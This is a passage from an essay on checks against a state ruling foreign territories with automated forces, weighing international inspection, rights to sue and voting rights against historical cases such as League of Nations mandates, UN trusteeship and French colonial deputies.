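An international body would be more independent, but past examples are discouraging. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave several former German and Ottoman territories to other countries to govern as "mandates", and set up a commission to examine the governing countries' annual reports. In 1922 South Africa, which held the mandate for South West Africa, sent aircraft to bomb the Bondelswarts, a Nama people who were resisting a tax on dogs. Its forces killed about a hundred of them, including women and children. The commission criticised South Africa but had no power to punish it.

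The United Nations gave its own supervisors more authority, allowing them to visit the territories and receive complaints directly from the inhabitants. In 1954 people in the Marshall Islands petitioned the supervisors to stop American nuclear tests, but the United States went on testing there until 1958.

Inspectors of an automated force could have much better evidence, since the machines' logs might record every order and every shot. They would still need the occupying power to hand over the logs, and other states to act on what they found. The United Nations Security Council could order sanctions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are among the five permanent members that can each veto them.

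### Rights to sue and to vote

Affected people could also have a legal right to challenge a decision before it took effect. The metropole's judges, who have sometimes ruled against their own governments, would enforce it. In 2006 the United States Congress tried to stop prisoners at Guantánamo from asking a court for a hearing, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down two years later. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so in Britain the same right would last only as long as Parliament allowed it. A right to sue would help most the people who could get a court order before the government removed them, because compensation decades later is a poor substitute for a home.

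Giving foreign subjects the vote has the better record as a restraint. A few African and other colonial deputies got the French parliament to abolish forced labour in the colonies within months of taking their seats. Electoral officials and courts would enforce the right to vote, and politicians who needed the new voters would have a reason to defend it.

The vote would help a small people less than a large one. Fifty thousand islanders in an electorate of fifty million would cast 0.1 percent of the votes, so they might decide a very close election but would otherwise need allies. A large people would have real power, so existing voters might refuse to admit it. De Gaulle chose to give up Algeria rather than share France with nine million Muslims. That was the better outcome for the Algerians, who wanted a state of their own. But a people whose land held minerals that the metropole badly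 wanted might get neither the vote nor independence.

Votes also protect people only while governments have to respect elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting will lose much of its power once states stop needing their citizens. If they are right, the new voters' ballots would lose much of their power too.
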